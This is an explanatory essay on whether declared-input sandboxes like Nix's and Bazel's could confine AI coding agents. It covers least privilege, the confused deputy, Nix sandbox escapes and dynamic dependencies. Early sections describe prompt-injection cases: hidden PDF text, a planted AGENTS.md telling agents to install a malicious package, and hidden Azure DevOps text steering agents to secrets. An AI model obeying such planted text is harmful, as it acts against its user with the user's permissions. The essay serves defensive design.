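# Declared-input sandboxes for build steps and for AI agents: can they limit reads and writes without blocking useful work?

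## Build steps, AI agents and the rules that limit a program

A compiler is a program that reads source code and the libraries it uses, and writes a version that a computer can run. A programmer can usually list those input files before the compiler starts, and the operating system can then hide everything else on the machine from it. Nix, a package manager (software that builds and installs other software), runs compilers this way. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving its result and choosing the next. If the programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in the same source code, it is unclear whether anyone can list beforehand the files it will need.

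If the answer is no, the agent either works with access to far more than the job requires or keeps running into locked doors.

### What a build step does and what an agent does

A build step is one run of a program, such as a compiler, that turns given files into new files. Building a large project takes many steps, and later steps use the results of earlier ones. For example, one step compiles a source file, and a later step joins the compiled pieces into a finished program. Before the program starts, whoever sets up the step can name its declared inputs, which are the files, packages or other resources that the program may read. The compiler's own code then determines what it does with them. A comment such as "delete the tests" in a source file has no effect, because compilers skip comments.

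An agent instead works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, notes on the current folder and the permissions in force, and finally the user's request. The model can respond with a final answer or with a tool call, which is a request for an action such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a service. Here it requests a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the tool call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can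 take hundreds of tool calls.

In this loop, the model only produces text. The harness, or a program that the harness starts, reads from and writes to the disk. A limit on the agent can therefore be enforced outside the model, at the point where a tool call turns into an action.

The loop also puts the file's contents into the same prompt as the user's request. In Bolin's example, the README opens with a command for installing Codex. It is meant for human readers, and the model has to infer from context that nobody has asked it to run the command.

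Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, has a longer example. Given a request to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them and run the tests again. Which files it reads depends on the errors, which aren't known until the tests have run. The guide presents this as a convenience because users don't need to specify which files to read or which commands to run, but it also makes a list of declared inputs difficult to write.

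### Whose permissions a program holds

On most personal computers, a program starts with all the permissions of the user who runs it. Anthropic says that Claude Code can run any command its user could run, subject to the approval settings the user has chosen. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files that commonly hold secrets, such as cloud access keys and plain-text Git passwords in the user's home folder. Some of the listed files, such as the `.env` files in which programmers keep database passwords, are often in the project folder with the code that the agent has to read.

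A compiler started by the same user could read all of these files too. People accept this because the compiler's behaviour is fixed in its code, so an attacker who wanted it to steal keys would generally have to tamper with it or find a flaw in it. With an agent, an attacker may only need to leave text where the agent will read it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the text steers the agent towards something its user did not ask for.

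In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. One version contained a sixth problem that software could extract but a person looking at the page could not see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document, but they still solved the sixth problem. The hidden text had changed their task, though it caused no harm in this case.

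Other cases involve malicious instructions. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a planted file called AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents treat files with that name as project instructions, and this one told the agent to install a known malicious package. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not establish how the file had got there. In its own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where teams store code and track work, can steer a coding agent to sensitive data. The agent reaches the data with the developer's permissions, so the hidden text does not need to grant it any access.

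In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection cannot be prevented the way SQL injection can. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a carelessly written website passes it to the database as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Training a model to favour its user's instructions, or marking the untrusted parts of a prompt, makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not create that boundary.

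*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it according to the test's criteria. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. They had an advantage because they could see the full conversation.

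Some newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts still got through 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These gains make a careless agent less dangerous, but they are still a poor reason to give it unrestricted access to the machine. Even if 1% of attacks worked, 129 independent attacks would all fail more than a quarter of the time. An attacker can also leave the same text in many places, and a model can make a damaging mistake with no attacker involved. If the operating system blocks access to a file, the agent can't open it in any of these cases.

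### Deny by default and least privilege

The standard terms for such refusals come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles for mechanisms that control what programs may do with stored information. Three of these principles matter most here.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the first "fail-safe defaults" and credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. It is now usually called deny by default, meaning that everything is forbidden unless explicitly allowed. Their argument is that a design mistake in a system that grants access explicitly tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a system that lists forbidden things tends to allow access that may never be noticed in normal use.

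Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. On their account, it mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, since fewer programs could have misused any given permission. Neither benefit depends on predicting what will go wrong, so the principle suits agents well. A user who can't predict what an untrusted web page will cause an agent to do can still deny the agent access to cloud keys.

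The remaining principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder call psychological acceptability, requires an interface easy enough to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly. It conflicts with the other two because the tighter the permissions, the more often someone has to work out what a program needs and write it down. People who tire of this tend to allow everything, so a strict scheme can leave a machine unprotected.

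A sandbox puts these principles into effect by limiting, from outside the program, which files, networks and processes the program can reach. The 1975 glossary doesn't define "sandbox", but it defines a "domain" as the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly, and a sandbox is a deliberately small domain. The limits have to be enforced from outside because input can lead an agent to break a rule that it enforces on itself. For example, a model weighs a prompt instruction not to read the `.env` file against the other text it receives, so it may still read the file. If the sandbox leaves the file out, the model can't read it.

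### The confused deputy

Programs with fixed code can also be unsafe, so agents are not the only programs that need these rules. The classic example is a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells this "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also set the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler its own permission, the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory.

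SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing file. One user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler then tried to open BILL for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first. By Hardy's analysis, it became wrong when the staff granted the license, and nobody could have seen this without examining every place in the compiler that writes a file. The obvious repairs don't work. The compiler can't block output to every file in SYSX, because some users may have a legitimate reason to send it there. It can't check only for the name BILL, because SYSX holds other sensitive files and will hold more.

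The problem arose because the compiler ran with both the user's permissions and its own, and had no way to specify which set to use for a particular write. It is called a "confused deputy" because a deputy acts on someone else's behalf, and the compiler acted for two principals without being able to separate their permissions. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two sets, but some of its programs soon turned out to need more than two.

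Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. Instead of typing a file name, the user would pass the compiler a ticket for the output file. Because the ticket both names the file and grants access to it, a user without a ticket for BILL could not direct the compiler's output there. A sandbox built from declared inputs is somewhat similar, since the list a build step uses to find its files also determines which files it can open.

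Agents make the old problem worse, because someone whose text hijacks an agent can choose the action as well as the file, whereas the Tymshare user could choose only which file the compiler overwrote. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and recommends that designers use fixed safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do.

### Missing and excess permission

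Hardy mentions a second symptom at Tymshare, in the rules for opening files. Each clause the staff added to allow a new kind of access created a security hole in previously secure programs, and each restriction they added broke programs doing legitimate work. The last version of the rule that Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Those are the two ways any limit on a program can go wrong. A missing permission is access the task needs but the sandbox refuses, and an excess permission is access the sandbox allows but the task does not need. If N is the set of things the task needs and A is the set the sandbox allows, the missing permissions are those in N but not in A, and the excess permissions are those in A but not in N.

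It is easy to avoid giving a program too few permissions, or too many, but hard to avoid both. A program that runs with all its user's permissions has everything the user could give it, which is far more than it needs. An empty sandbox grants no excess permissions, but the program can't do any work in it. The same trade-off affects a proposal that David C relays from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. This works well for a program that sorts email from strangers. But if the rule is applied strictly, a coding agent that has just looked up an error message on a public web page can no longer edit the code it was meant to repair.

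A missing permission usually gets noticed because it stops the work, while an excess permission can sit unused for years. The danger of an excess permission depends on what it exposes. Needless access to a spare copy of the README is harmless, but needless access to a cloud key could lead to the loss of a company's customer data, so the number of surplus permissions is a poor measure of the danger. When a sandbox blocks an agent's request for a file, the task may have needed the file, or the sandbox may have stopped an attack. David C suggests watching failed tool calls because they may be signs of an attack.

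A careful person can make N and A nearly the same for a compiler, because N is settled before the compiler runs. When an agent fixes a bug, N depends on where the bug is, which the agent has to find out as part of the job.

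## How Nix limits a build step to its declared inputs and outputs

Whoever writes a Nix build step must list what the step needs, and Nix creates the sandbox from that list. A Nix tutorial on packaging software gives a small example, icat, a program that shows images in a terminal. Compiling icat requires a C compiler and an image library called Imlib2.

### Writing the list

Nix specifies a build step in a derivation. According to Nix's *Store Derivation and Deriving Path*, a derivation consists of a name, a set of inputs, a set of outputs, the type of machine the step needs, and a command. The command is a program, called the builder, with its arguments and environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts). Whoever creates the derivation has to list every input in the inputs field, because Nix doesn't search the command for file names to work out what the step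 will read. Package authors usually write a line such as `buildInputs = [ imlib2 ]`, which Nix's language interpreter turns into the full entry.

Nix keeps inputs and outputs in one directory, `/nix/store`. Each item's name there starts with a hash, a string that Nix computes from some data and that changes if the data changes. For a compiled package, Nix normally computes the hash from the derivation rather than the finished files, so it can determine the output path before the compiler runs. Nix also copies the package's own source files into the store so that nobody can edit them during a build.

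Listing the libraries icat needs takes trial and error in the tutorial. The first list leaves out Imlib2, and the compiler stops because it can't find `Imlib2.h`. With Imlib2 added, the compiler gets further, but `Imlib2.h` includes a file from X11, the window system, so the compiler stops again until X11's library is added too. These missing permissions are easy to fix because the compiler stops at the same place every time and its error message names the missing file.

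### Preparing the environment

Once all the inputs exist, Nix sets up the surroundings in which the builder will run. The reference manual specifies them from the builder's point of view. By the account in Nix's *Building*, a sandboxed builder finds:

- the closure of its inputs, meaning the declared inputs and everything they refer to, directly or indirectly, in the store directory
- a fresh temporary directory to work in, empty except, in some builds, for a few files that hold the derivation's own settings
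- a handful of basic devices, such as the null device and the random number generator, and on Linux some information about running processes
- minimal information about users and groups
- a network with only a loopback connection, through which programs inside the sandbox can talk to each other but not to the outside
- environment variables that come from the derivation and from a short fixed set, with nothing from the user's shell.

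A fixed-output derivation, which may use the network because its author declared the hash of its result beforehand, is the main exception.

Environment variables matter because a programmer's shell often uses them to hold access keys and settings that change how a compiler behaves. *Working Derivation*, a lesson in the introductory series Nix Pills, has a builder print every variable it receives, which takes 17 lines. `HOME`, which normally contains the path to the user's home folder, is set to the nonexistent directory `/homeless-shelter`. `PATH`, the list of folders in which a shell looks for programs, is set to `/path-not-set`. The build script therefore has to assemble its own `PATH` from packages in its inputs, as the lesson's script for compiling a C file does in its first line.

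A tool that looks for its settings in the home folder finds no such folder, so a build that depends on those settings usually fails straight away on its author's machine. If the build could read the real home folder, it might work on that machine for months and then fail on a colleague's. The guide *the build sandbox* gives other examples, including a script that looks for the system's security certificates and a build that tries to download a dependency halfway through.

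### How the operating system enforces the limits

On Linux, Nix uses namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that all processes on the machine would otherwise share. According to the Nix configuration manual, each build gets private namespaces for the file tree, the network, the list of processes, the channels processes use to exchange data, and the machine's host name.

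Nix restricts the builder mainly through the private file tree. It creates a new tree and attaches only the store items in the closure, all read-only. If the user keeps passwords in `/home/ana/.env`, the builder gets a "no such file" error when it tries to open that path, because its tree doesn't contain that folder. It also can't list the user's other packages, even though they are in the same directory as its inputs on the real disk. Nix also blocks certain risky system calls and prevents the builder from gaining privileges through programs like `sudo`.

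macOS has no such namespaces. There, Nix generates a profile of permitted paths and operations, and Apple's own sandbox applies it to the builder. The result is similar for files but weaker for the network: Lix's *Multi-User Mode*, from the manual of a separately maintained version of Nix, notes that macOS can't give each process its own loopback connection.

Nix has sandboxed Linux builds by default since version 2.2 in 2019, according to the survey *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026). On macOS, users have to turn the sandbox on. Even on Linux, if the kernel doesn't allow a sandbox, Nix by default runs the build without one. An administrator can turn this fallback off, which is advisable for anyone who wants the sandbox for protection.

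Many builds would work without any enforcement. In *nix-build in under 100 lines*, Zakaria (2026) wrote a replacement for Nix's build command, without a sandbox, to show how little a build involves. It builds the inputs first, clears the environment, sets the output path, runs the builder and checks that the output exists. That was enough to build GNU Hello, a small but real package. Unsandboxed builds go wrong less often than one might expect because, according to the manual, the hashes make store paths hard to guess, so a well-behaved program is unlikely to come across a package it wasn't given.

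This holds for a compiler, which opens the files it has been told about, but it would not hold for an AI agent, which routinely lists and searches folders to find out what is there. One listing of `/nix/store` would give the agent every path, so its limits would have to depend on the private file tree.

### The builder can read the whole closure

The closure is larger than the list that the author wrote. Let D be the set of declared inputs, and let refs(X) be all the store items that the items in X refer to. The closure is then

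C(D) = D ∪ refs(D) ∪ refs(refs(D)) ∪ …

and so on until a round adds nothing new. The compiler's messages in the icat tutorial show the effect. While compiling `icat.c`, the compiler reads a file called `stdio.h` from a package named glibc, the standard C library. The icat recipe never mentions glibc. It asks for Nix's standard build environment, and the C library comes with that.

Nix can't leave these extra items out, because the compiler loads libraries from fixed store paths and wouldn't start without those libraries. Nix's *Store Object* states the general rule that the store may contain an item only if it also contains everything the item refers to.

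A Nix sandbox grants much more permission than least privilege would allow, because the builder never opens most of what is in the closure. The excess is mostly harmless, since it usually consists of published software that anyone could download. Store items and the items they refer to never change, so a person could check the complete list of readable packages before the builder starts. Few sandboxes that start from a user's ordinary permissions allow this check.

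*The Nix sandbox is a hidden input* (Zakaria, 2026) shows that a builder can also read paths that its derivation doesn't declare. A machine's administrator can add paths to every sandbox through the `sandbox-paths` setting, and many Nix installations come with one already added, a basic shell at `/bin/sh`. If H is the set of these added paths, which no derivation records, the builder can read C(D) ∪ H, along with the devices and system information listed above.

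Zakaria demonstrated the consequence with a derivation that looks for a file called `/truth`. If the file exists, the builder reads the answer to 2 + 2 from it, and otherwise it uses 4. The first run produced "2 + 2 = 4". Zakaria deleted the result and ran the same derivation with an added path that put a 5 in `/truth`. This run produced "2 + 2 = 5" at the same output path, so nobody could tell the two results apart by name.

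The same thing had already happened to Zakaria by accident. Guix, a system that split off from Nix long ago, has no `/bin/sh` in its sandbox. While building Guix's version of the Java development kit with Nix, Zakaria ran into a script that fails harmlessly under Guix because that shell is missing. Under Nix the script ran, and the finished package was broken. By then Zakaria had uploaded the broken package to a cache and kept getting it back from there.

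Including H in the hash would close the gap, but Zakaria argues that it would also make Nix unusable, because two machines with slightly different shells could no longer share any packages. For limiting a program, who controls H matters more. Only the administrator and users whom the administrator trusts can change H, so a builder cannot widen its own sandbox.

### Where the builder can write

Nix limits lasting writes much more tightly than reads. A builder can write to one path for each declared output, to its temporary directory, and to some private scratch memory. The other store paths in its file tree are read-only. Nix passes each output path to the builder in an environment variable (`$out` for a package with a single output) and ensures that nothing exists at that path when the builder starts.

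Nix keeps only the declared outputs of a build. In the tutorial, icat compiles but the build still fails, because icat's own build instructions have no install step. The finished program is in the temporary directory, which Nix normally deletes. Fixing this takes two more commands, one to create a folder inside `$out` and one to copy icat into it.

This kind of sandbox would have stopped Tymshare's compiler from overwriting the billing file. If someone gives a Nix builder the name of an existing file, the builder can't write to it, because its only lasting output is a new item that nobody else is using yet.

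Nix limits where the builder writes but barely restricts what it writes, so the builder can put any files in `$out`. The builder's printed messages also leave the sandbox, because Nix stores them in a log for people to read. The log has no effect on the build, but it could affect an agent that runs the build and then reads the log to diagnose a failure.

### Processing the outputs

When the builder exits, Nix checks its exit code. If the code is zero, the build succeeded, and Nix turns the files at the output paths into store items. Any other code means the build failed.

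After a build step finishes, Nix first normalises the permissions and timestamps of the output files. Otherwise, two runs of the same compiler at different times would produce files with different timestamps, even if their contents were identical.

Nix then searches the output files for the hash in each input's name and records a reference to every input whose hash it finds, so nobody has to declare what icat needs in order to run. The compiled icat has to load Imlib2 whenever it runs, so its program file contains the path of the Imlib2 package, including the hash, and Nix records a reference to Imlib2. The compiler's hash usually doesn't appear in the finished program, so Nix usually records no reference to the compiler.

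These records determine what later build steps can read. If another package declares icat as an input, Nix uses them to put both icat and Imlib2 in that package's sandbox. Nix also counts a hash that ends up in a file by chance, such as in a leftover debugging message, as a reference, which enlarges every closure that includes the file. The scan would miss a path that the builder had stored in compressed form.

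All of this happens after the builder has exited or Nix has killed it. The manual calls what Nix handles at this stage "inert data". If the builder were still running, it could change a file after Nix checked it but before Nix stored it. The same order would suit some agent tasks. An agent that spends an hour editing a private copy of a project could hand over its changes all at once, after the harness has stopped every process the agent started.

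### Bazel hides less

Bazel, a build tool from Google, also requires each build step to declare its inputs, and it runs the step in a working directory that contains only those inputs. A compiler that looks for an undeclared file by its relative path won't find it. But according to Bazel's documentation, processes can still read any file on the system if they know its full path, so a build script can open `/home/ana/.env` under Bazel but not under Nix.

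Bazel is stricter about writes. On Linux, its main sandbox makes the file system read-only except for the step's own directory. The documentation gives the example of a faulty test that would otherwise delete the user's home folder. Blocking the network is optional. If the operating system doesn't support the main sandbox, as in many Docker containers, Bazel silently switches to a weaker one made only of links to the declared files, unless the user has set it to stop instead.

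This design is reasonable for Bazel's purpose. Bazel reuses old results when a step's declared inputs haven't changed, so if the step has also read an undeclared file, Bazel will keep reusing a result that is out of date. Most such reads are accidental, and a step is unlikely to use the full path of a user's password file by accident. Sandboxing also rarely slows Linux builds by more than a few percent. For an agent, though, the same design would protect the user's files from damage but leave the user's secrets readable.

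### Reproducibility and security

Nix hides more from a build step than Bazel does, but neither tool began doing so to keep secrets. The Nix manual gives determinism as the main aim of the build process, meaning that a build that has succeeded once should keep succeeding. Because Nix stores and reuses finished packages, a package that compiled only thanks to an undeclared file could go unnoticed until someone made a small change to the derivation and the build failed for an unrelated reason.

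Hiding undeclared files serves both aims, but a sandbox built for one may not be adequate for the other. OSV's *CVE-2024-51481* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how some download steps built into Nix ran outside the macOS sandbox. In it, the developers say the sandbox "is not primarily intended as a security mechanism", but that it can still reduce the harm from other flaws by limiting what a build can reach.

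Nix also aims to stop people who share a store from slipping malicious code into packages that others use. Determinate Systems' *Security* explains that a privileged background program, the daemon, therefore owns the store, while builders run under special accounts with few rights. Because the daemon has this control over the store, a flaw in it is serious.

In April 2026 Nix disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could submit builds, by default every user of the machine, overwrite files with the daemon's permissions and take full control. OSV's *CVE-2026-39860* (2026) classes it as a sandbox escape and rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. The fix for an earlier vulnerability had introduced the flaw, which affected sandboxed builds on Linux but not on macOS. According to a timeline in Nix's advisory thread (2026), the developers learned of it on 1 April and released corrected versions on 7 April.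 In the meantime they moved the project's official build machines to Lix, which did not have the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-64846* describes another escape, fixed in Nix 2.35.0, that let a build create or empty files outside the sandbox but not choose what went into them.

The people who reorganised their build machines over a holiday weekend probably saw the sandbox as more than an aid to tidy builds, but treating escapes as emergencies doesn't guarantee that there won't be any. The Lix team regards sandbox escapes as serious security bugs and still advises against building untrusted code on any machine where keeping users apart really matters. It points out that the daemon is a large old program that runs with full privileges, far fewer people have examined the sandbox than have examined Docker's, and the sandbox leaves open some kernel features that Docker blocks and that have had many bugs.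 The Nix project follows similar advice, testing outsiders' proposed changes on separate machines whose results never reach the official package cache.

These weaknesses come from how Nix currently enforces declared inputs, not from the idea of declared inputs. The manual deliberately specifies only what the builder can observe, and it mentions virtual machines as one way to provide that environment. To confine a hostile program, someone could keep the closure, the single output path and the late collection of results, but run the program in a virtual machine instead of using namespaces.

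A commenter in the forum thread *Pre-disclosure announcement* (2025) pointed out that the sandbox protects only people who never run what they have built outside a sandbox. Most people compile a program to use it. If someone had tampered with icat's source code, Nix could confine the compiler perfectly, but icat would still have access to every file in the user's home folder once the user started it from an ordinary terminal.

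## How build systems deal with inputs nobody declared

The usual remedy for a forgotten input is to read the error and add the input to the list. In the icat tutorial, the author did this when the compiler's error showed that a library was missing. Anyone who builds icat from the corrected recipe gets the full list, so a few minutes of one person's work can serve thousands of builds.

*Sandboxing*, part of the manual for Dune, a build tool for the programming language OCaml, explains that it is often hard to know in advance which files a command will read. Dune can't look inside an external program, so a person has to list the program's inputs. Like Bazel, Dune can expose mistakes in that list by running the program in a folder that contains only the declared files. The program can still use the network and read the user's environment variables, and Dune's developers warn that the sandbox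 is not a security feature.

Without a sandbox, a forgotten input may cause no error. Curtsinger and Barowy (2021), in *LAFORGE*, give the example of a source file `x.c` that includes `x.h`, when the build's author has declared only `x.c`. The first build works because both files are on the disk. If a programmer then changes `x.h`, the declared input hasn't changed, so the build tool keeps the old compiled version. Such mistakes are common. Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt (2020), in *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies*, cite a study in which Bezemer and colleagues found over 1.2 million undeclared dependencies in four projects that use the build tool Make.

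A sandbox exposes missing declarations but not unnecessary ones. Spall and colleagues point out that a Bazel build still works if its author declares files that the build never reads.

This approach also relies on running the same task repeatedly. A person who asks an agent to fix a bug usually wants it fixed once, so the corrected list may never be used.

### Fixed-output derivations

Some inputs aren't on the machine yet. Most packages start from source code that somebody has to download, but an ordinary Nix builder has no access to the internet. Nix handles downloads with fixed-output derivations. Nix's *Advanced Attributes* gives the example of `fetchurl`, a function that can download the source code of GNU Hello 2.1.1:

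1. The author writes down the file's web address and its hash. In practice, no two different files have the same hash.
2. Nix starts the builder with access to the network. It can also pass the builder selected environment variables from outside, such as proxy settings, which it never does for an ordinary derivation.
3. The builder downloads the file and writes it to the output path.
4. Nix computes the hash of the result and compares it with the declared hash.
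5. If the hashes match, later steps can use the file. If they don't, the build fails.

Nix's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* uses the term "carefully controlled impurity" for letting a build step read undeclared inputs when its author has already specified what the output must contain. It argues that the step can pass information to later steps only through that output. If an attacker takes over the server a step downloads from and withholds or replaces the file, the build fails.

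Nix also forbids a fixed output from referring to other store items, so a download can't add packages to the closure of a later step. The output path depends on the name and the hash but not on the web address, so an author can switch to another server without forcing anyone to rebuild the packages that use the file. Otherwise, changing the address for the C library's source code would force a rebuild of almost every Linux package.

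The hash shows that the file is the one the author specified, but not that the author chose a trustworthy file. It also doesn't stop the builder from sending information out. A hostile builder could upload everything it can read and still produce the right file. In Nix this usually matters little, because the builder can read only its closure and a few system files. But a trusted user can also give these builders an access token for downloading from a private repository, which a hostile builder could leak despite the hash check.

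Opening the network has also weakened the sandbox itself. Fixed-output builders on Linux have traditionally shared the host's network namespace, which let them reach certain sockets that programs on the same machine use to exchange data. According to the release notes of Lix (2025), two exploits used this access to break out of the sandbox. Lix 2.94 can put these builders in a separate network that allows only ordinary internet traffic, but it doesn't do so by default because some existing builds might break.

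### Closed or open inputs, free or pinned output

Ordinary and fixed-output derivations differ in what the builder can read and in whether the result is fixed before the build. Nix's *Derivation Outputs and Types of Derivations* treats these as separate choices. In the table below, a builder with closed inputs can read only what its sandbox provides, while one with open inputs can also read from outside the sandbox, for example over the network. A pinned output must match a hash declared before the build, while a free output can have any contents.

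| | Free output | Pinned output |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed inputs** | ordinary derivation | not supported |
| **Open inputs** | impure derivation (experimental) | fixed-output derivation |

Nix doesn't support closed inputs with a pinned output because its developers think the only reason to pin an output is to make open inputs acceptable.

In Nix, an impure derivation's builder can use the network and may produce different output each time it runs. The Nix manual's example writes a few random bytes to its output. A more useful one might download today's exchange rates.

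Nix instead restricts the use of the result. Only a fixed-output derivation or another impure derivation can depend on an impure one. An ordinary step that turns the exchange rates into a web page would therefore have to become impure too. Nix names an ordinary output after its inputs, so if the step stayed ordinary, web pages from different days would end up at the same path. A fixed-output derivation can use the exchange rates because its result must match the derivation's own hash, whatever the rates are.

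Most of the work people give to agents needs inputs nobody has declared and an output nobody has fixed in advance. An agent fixing a bug may have to search the project or look up an error message online. Nobody can declare the hash of the repaired code beforehand, because computing it requires the repaired code. Nix supports this combination only experimentally, through impure derivations, which Lix removed in version 2.94.

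Parts of an agent's work do fit the pinned column. Many projects have a lock file, which lists the exact packages they use, often with a hash for each. Installing these packages requires the network, but the lock file already determines which ones the agent gets, so a separate step could download them for the agent and check their hashes.

A person can also pin an agent's output by reviewing a set of changes and approving exactly that version. This resembles Nix's rule for impure results, because nothing else uses the changes until someone has approved their contents. But by then the agent has already finished reading and may have sent some of what it read elsewhere.

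### Static and dynamic dependencies

A forgotten header file is a simple case because it could have been declared before the build. Other inputs can't be named until part of the work is done. According to Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020), one of the main ways build systems differ is whether dependencies are static, with all inputs known before work starts, or dynamic, with the result of one step determining what a later step needs.

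In an example from Spall and colleagues, a script lists the C files in a folder, compiles each one and links the results into a program. Adding another C file makes the script run another compiler command, without any change to the script. Nobody can write out the full list of commands without first listing the folder.

To put this more exactly, let r₁, …, rₖ be the results of the first k steps, and let Iₖ₊₁ be the set of inputs to the next step. The dependencies are static if Iₖ₊₁ is the same whatever the results turn out to be. They are dynamic if

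Iₖ₊₁ = f(r₁, …, rₖ)

for some rule f that takes the results into account. In the build script, f is a few lines of code that a person can read and test. In an agent, the language model plays the part of f, and the results can include text written by an attacker.

Specialists often call static build systems "applicative" and dynamic ones "monadic", after two ideas from functional programming. Hardly any tool is purely static, because almost all of them have an escape hatch, as jyn writes in *what is a build system, anyway?*. Mitchell (2014) gives two examples from Make. A Makefile, the file that tells Make what to build, can run a command and insert the output into its own text before Make works out the dependencies. It can also include rules from files that the build has produced.

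Programmers use the second of these to handle header files. The C compiler gcc can write out a list of the headers it reads as it compiles, and Make can include this list in its next run to tell when a header has changed. The first run needs no list because Make has to compile everything anyway.

### How Nix handles dynamic dependencies

In Nix, a step's inputs must be known before the step starts, but an earlier step can determine them. Nix normally evaluates the package recipes first, which produces all the derivations, and then builds them. This order causes problems when a recipe depends on something that only a build can produce, such as a lock file inside an archive that Nix hasn't downloaded yet.

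The oldest solution is import from derivation, in which a recipe reads a file that another derivation produces. According to Nix's *Import From Derivation*, Nix then pauses evaluation, builds the file, reads it and continues. The evaluator discovers these files one at a time, so Nix can't build them all in parallel or produce a complete build plan before the first build starts.

Zakaria (2025), in *An early look at Nix Dynamic Derivations*, measured the delay with a step that waits ten seconds and then writes a line of text. A recipe that included this line took 12.15 seconds to evaluate, before Zakaria had asked Nix to build anything. Import from derivation is on by default, but Nixpkgs, the main collection of Nix packages, bans it. Mosberger explains in a documentation change that the project's build service evaluates the entire collection, and pausing for one build after another would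 make that impractically slow.

Package authors get around the ban by running a separate tool before the build. The tool reads a project's lock file and writes Nix recipes for everything in it, which they store with the other recipes. The recipes are then fixed before the build starts, but somebody has to rerun the tool whenever the lock file changes.

The other two methods are experimental. With recursive Nix, a builder can call Nix from inside its own sandbox to build something else, then use the result in the same run. The builder can request a store item by name only if the item was already among its inputs or an earlier recursive call built it. The Nix developers want this restriction to prevent hidden dependencies and results that depend on what the store happens to contain.

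With dynamic derivations, a build step can produce another derivation, which Nix then builds. In Zakaria's test, evaluation took 0.28 seconds with a dynamic derivation. The ten-second wait moved into the build, which took about 11 seconds. Zakaria described the feature as "somewhat brittle" in March 2025, and trying it required one particular development version of Nix.

One tool already uses both features to build programs written in Go. According to Numtide's *Experimental Mode*, a first build step uses Go's own tools to find which packages the program imports. It then registers a separate derivation for each package and returns the complete set to Nix. This requires Nix 2.34 or later and several experimental features. Their future is uncertain, since the Nix developers reserve the right to change or remove experimental features at any time, and Lix dropped dynamic derivations together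 with impure ones.

With all of these methods, each new derivation's inputs are still declared before its builder starts, but the declaration comes later and a program may write it. The sandbox around each step can stay as strict as before.

Late declaration is fairly safe in Nix because the store contains mostly published software, which an attacker would gain little by reading. An attacker who tampered with the step that lists a program's imports could still make it request the wrong packages, and the finished program might be dangerous to run. An agent that could add any of its user's files to its own list would have much more to gain from reading them. The declaration would record that the agent asked for the user's cloud keys, for example, but something other than the agent would still have to decide whether to hand them over.

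### Recording inputs instead of declaring them

Some build tools require no declarations. The developer writes an ordinary list of commands, and the tool traces them, recording which files each command reads and writes.

Rattle, the research tool that Spall and colleagues built, runs commands in the order given. When a command finishes, Rattle stores the hashes of the files the command read and wrote. In the next build, it skips the command if all those files are unchanged. It also uses the records to find conflicts, such as two commands that write to the same file.

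A build tool can use declared inputs to work out which steps are safe to run at the same time. Rattle has only a list of commands, which doesn't show this, so it starts some commands early on the assumption that the build will run the same ones as last time. If this causes a conflict, Rattle restarts the whole build without starting any commands early.

Spall and colleagues measured the overhead on one small program, FSATrace. The full Rattle system took 7% longer than Make on Linux, mostly because of tracing, and 46% longer on Windows, partly because a Windows file can have several names. They then built successive versions of five real projects on Linux, and for most versions Rattle and Make took about the same time. With four threads, Make built the largest project, Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, from scratch nearly four times faster than Rattle, because Rattle had no earlier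 run to guess from. For small changes to Node.js, Rattle's best time was 12 seconds and Make's was 35, because Make kept regenerating files that hadn't changed.

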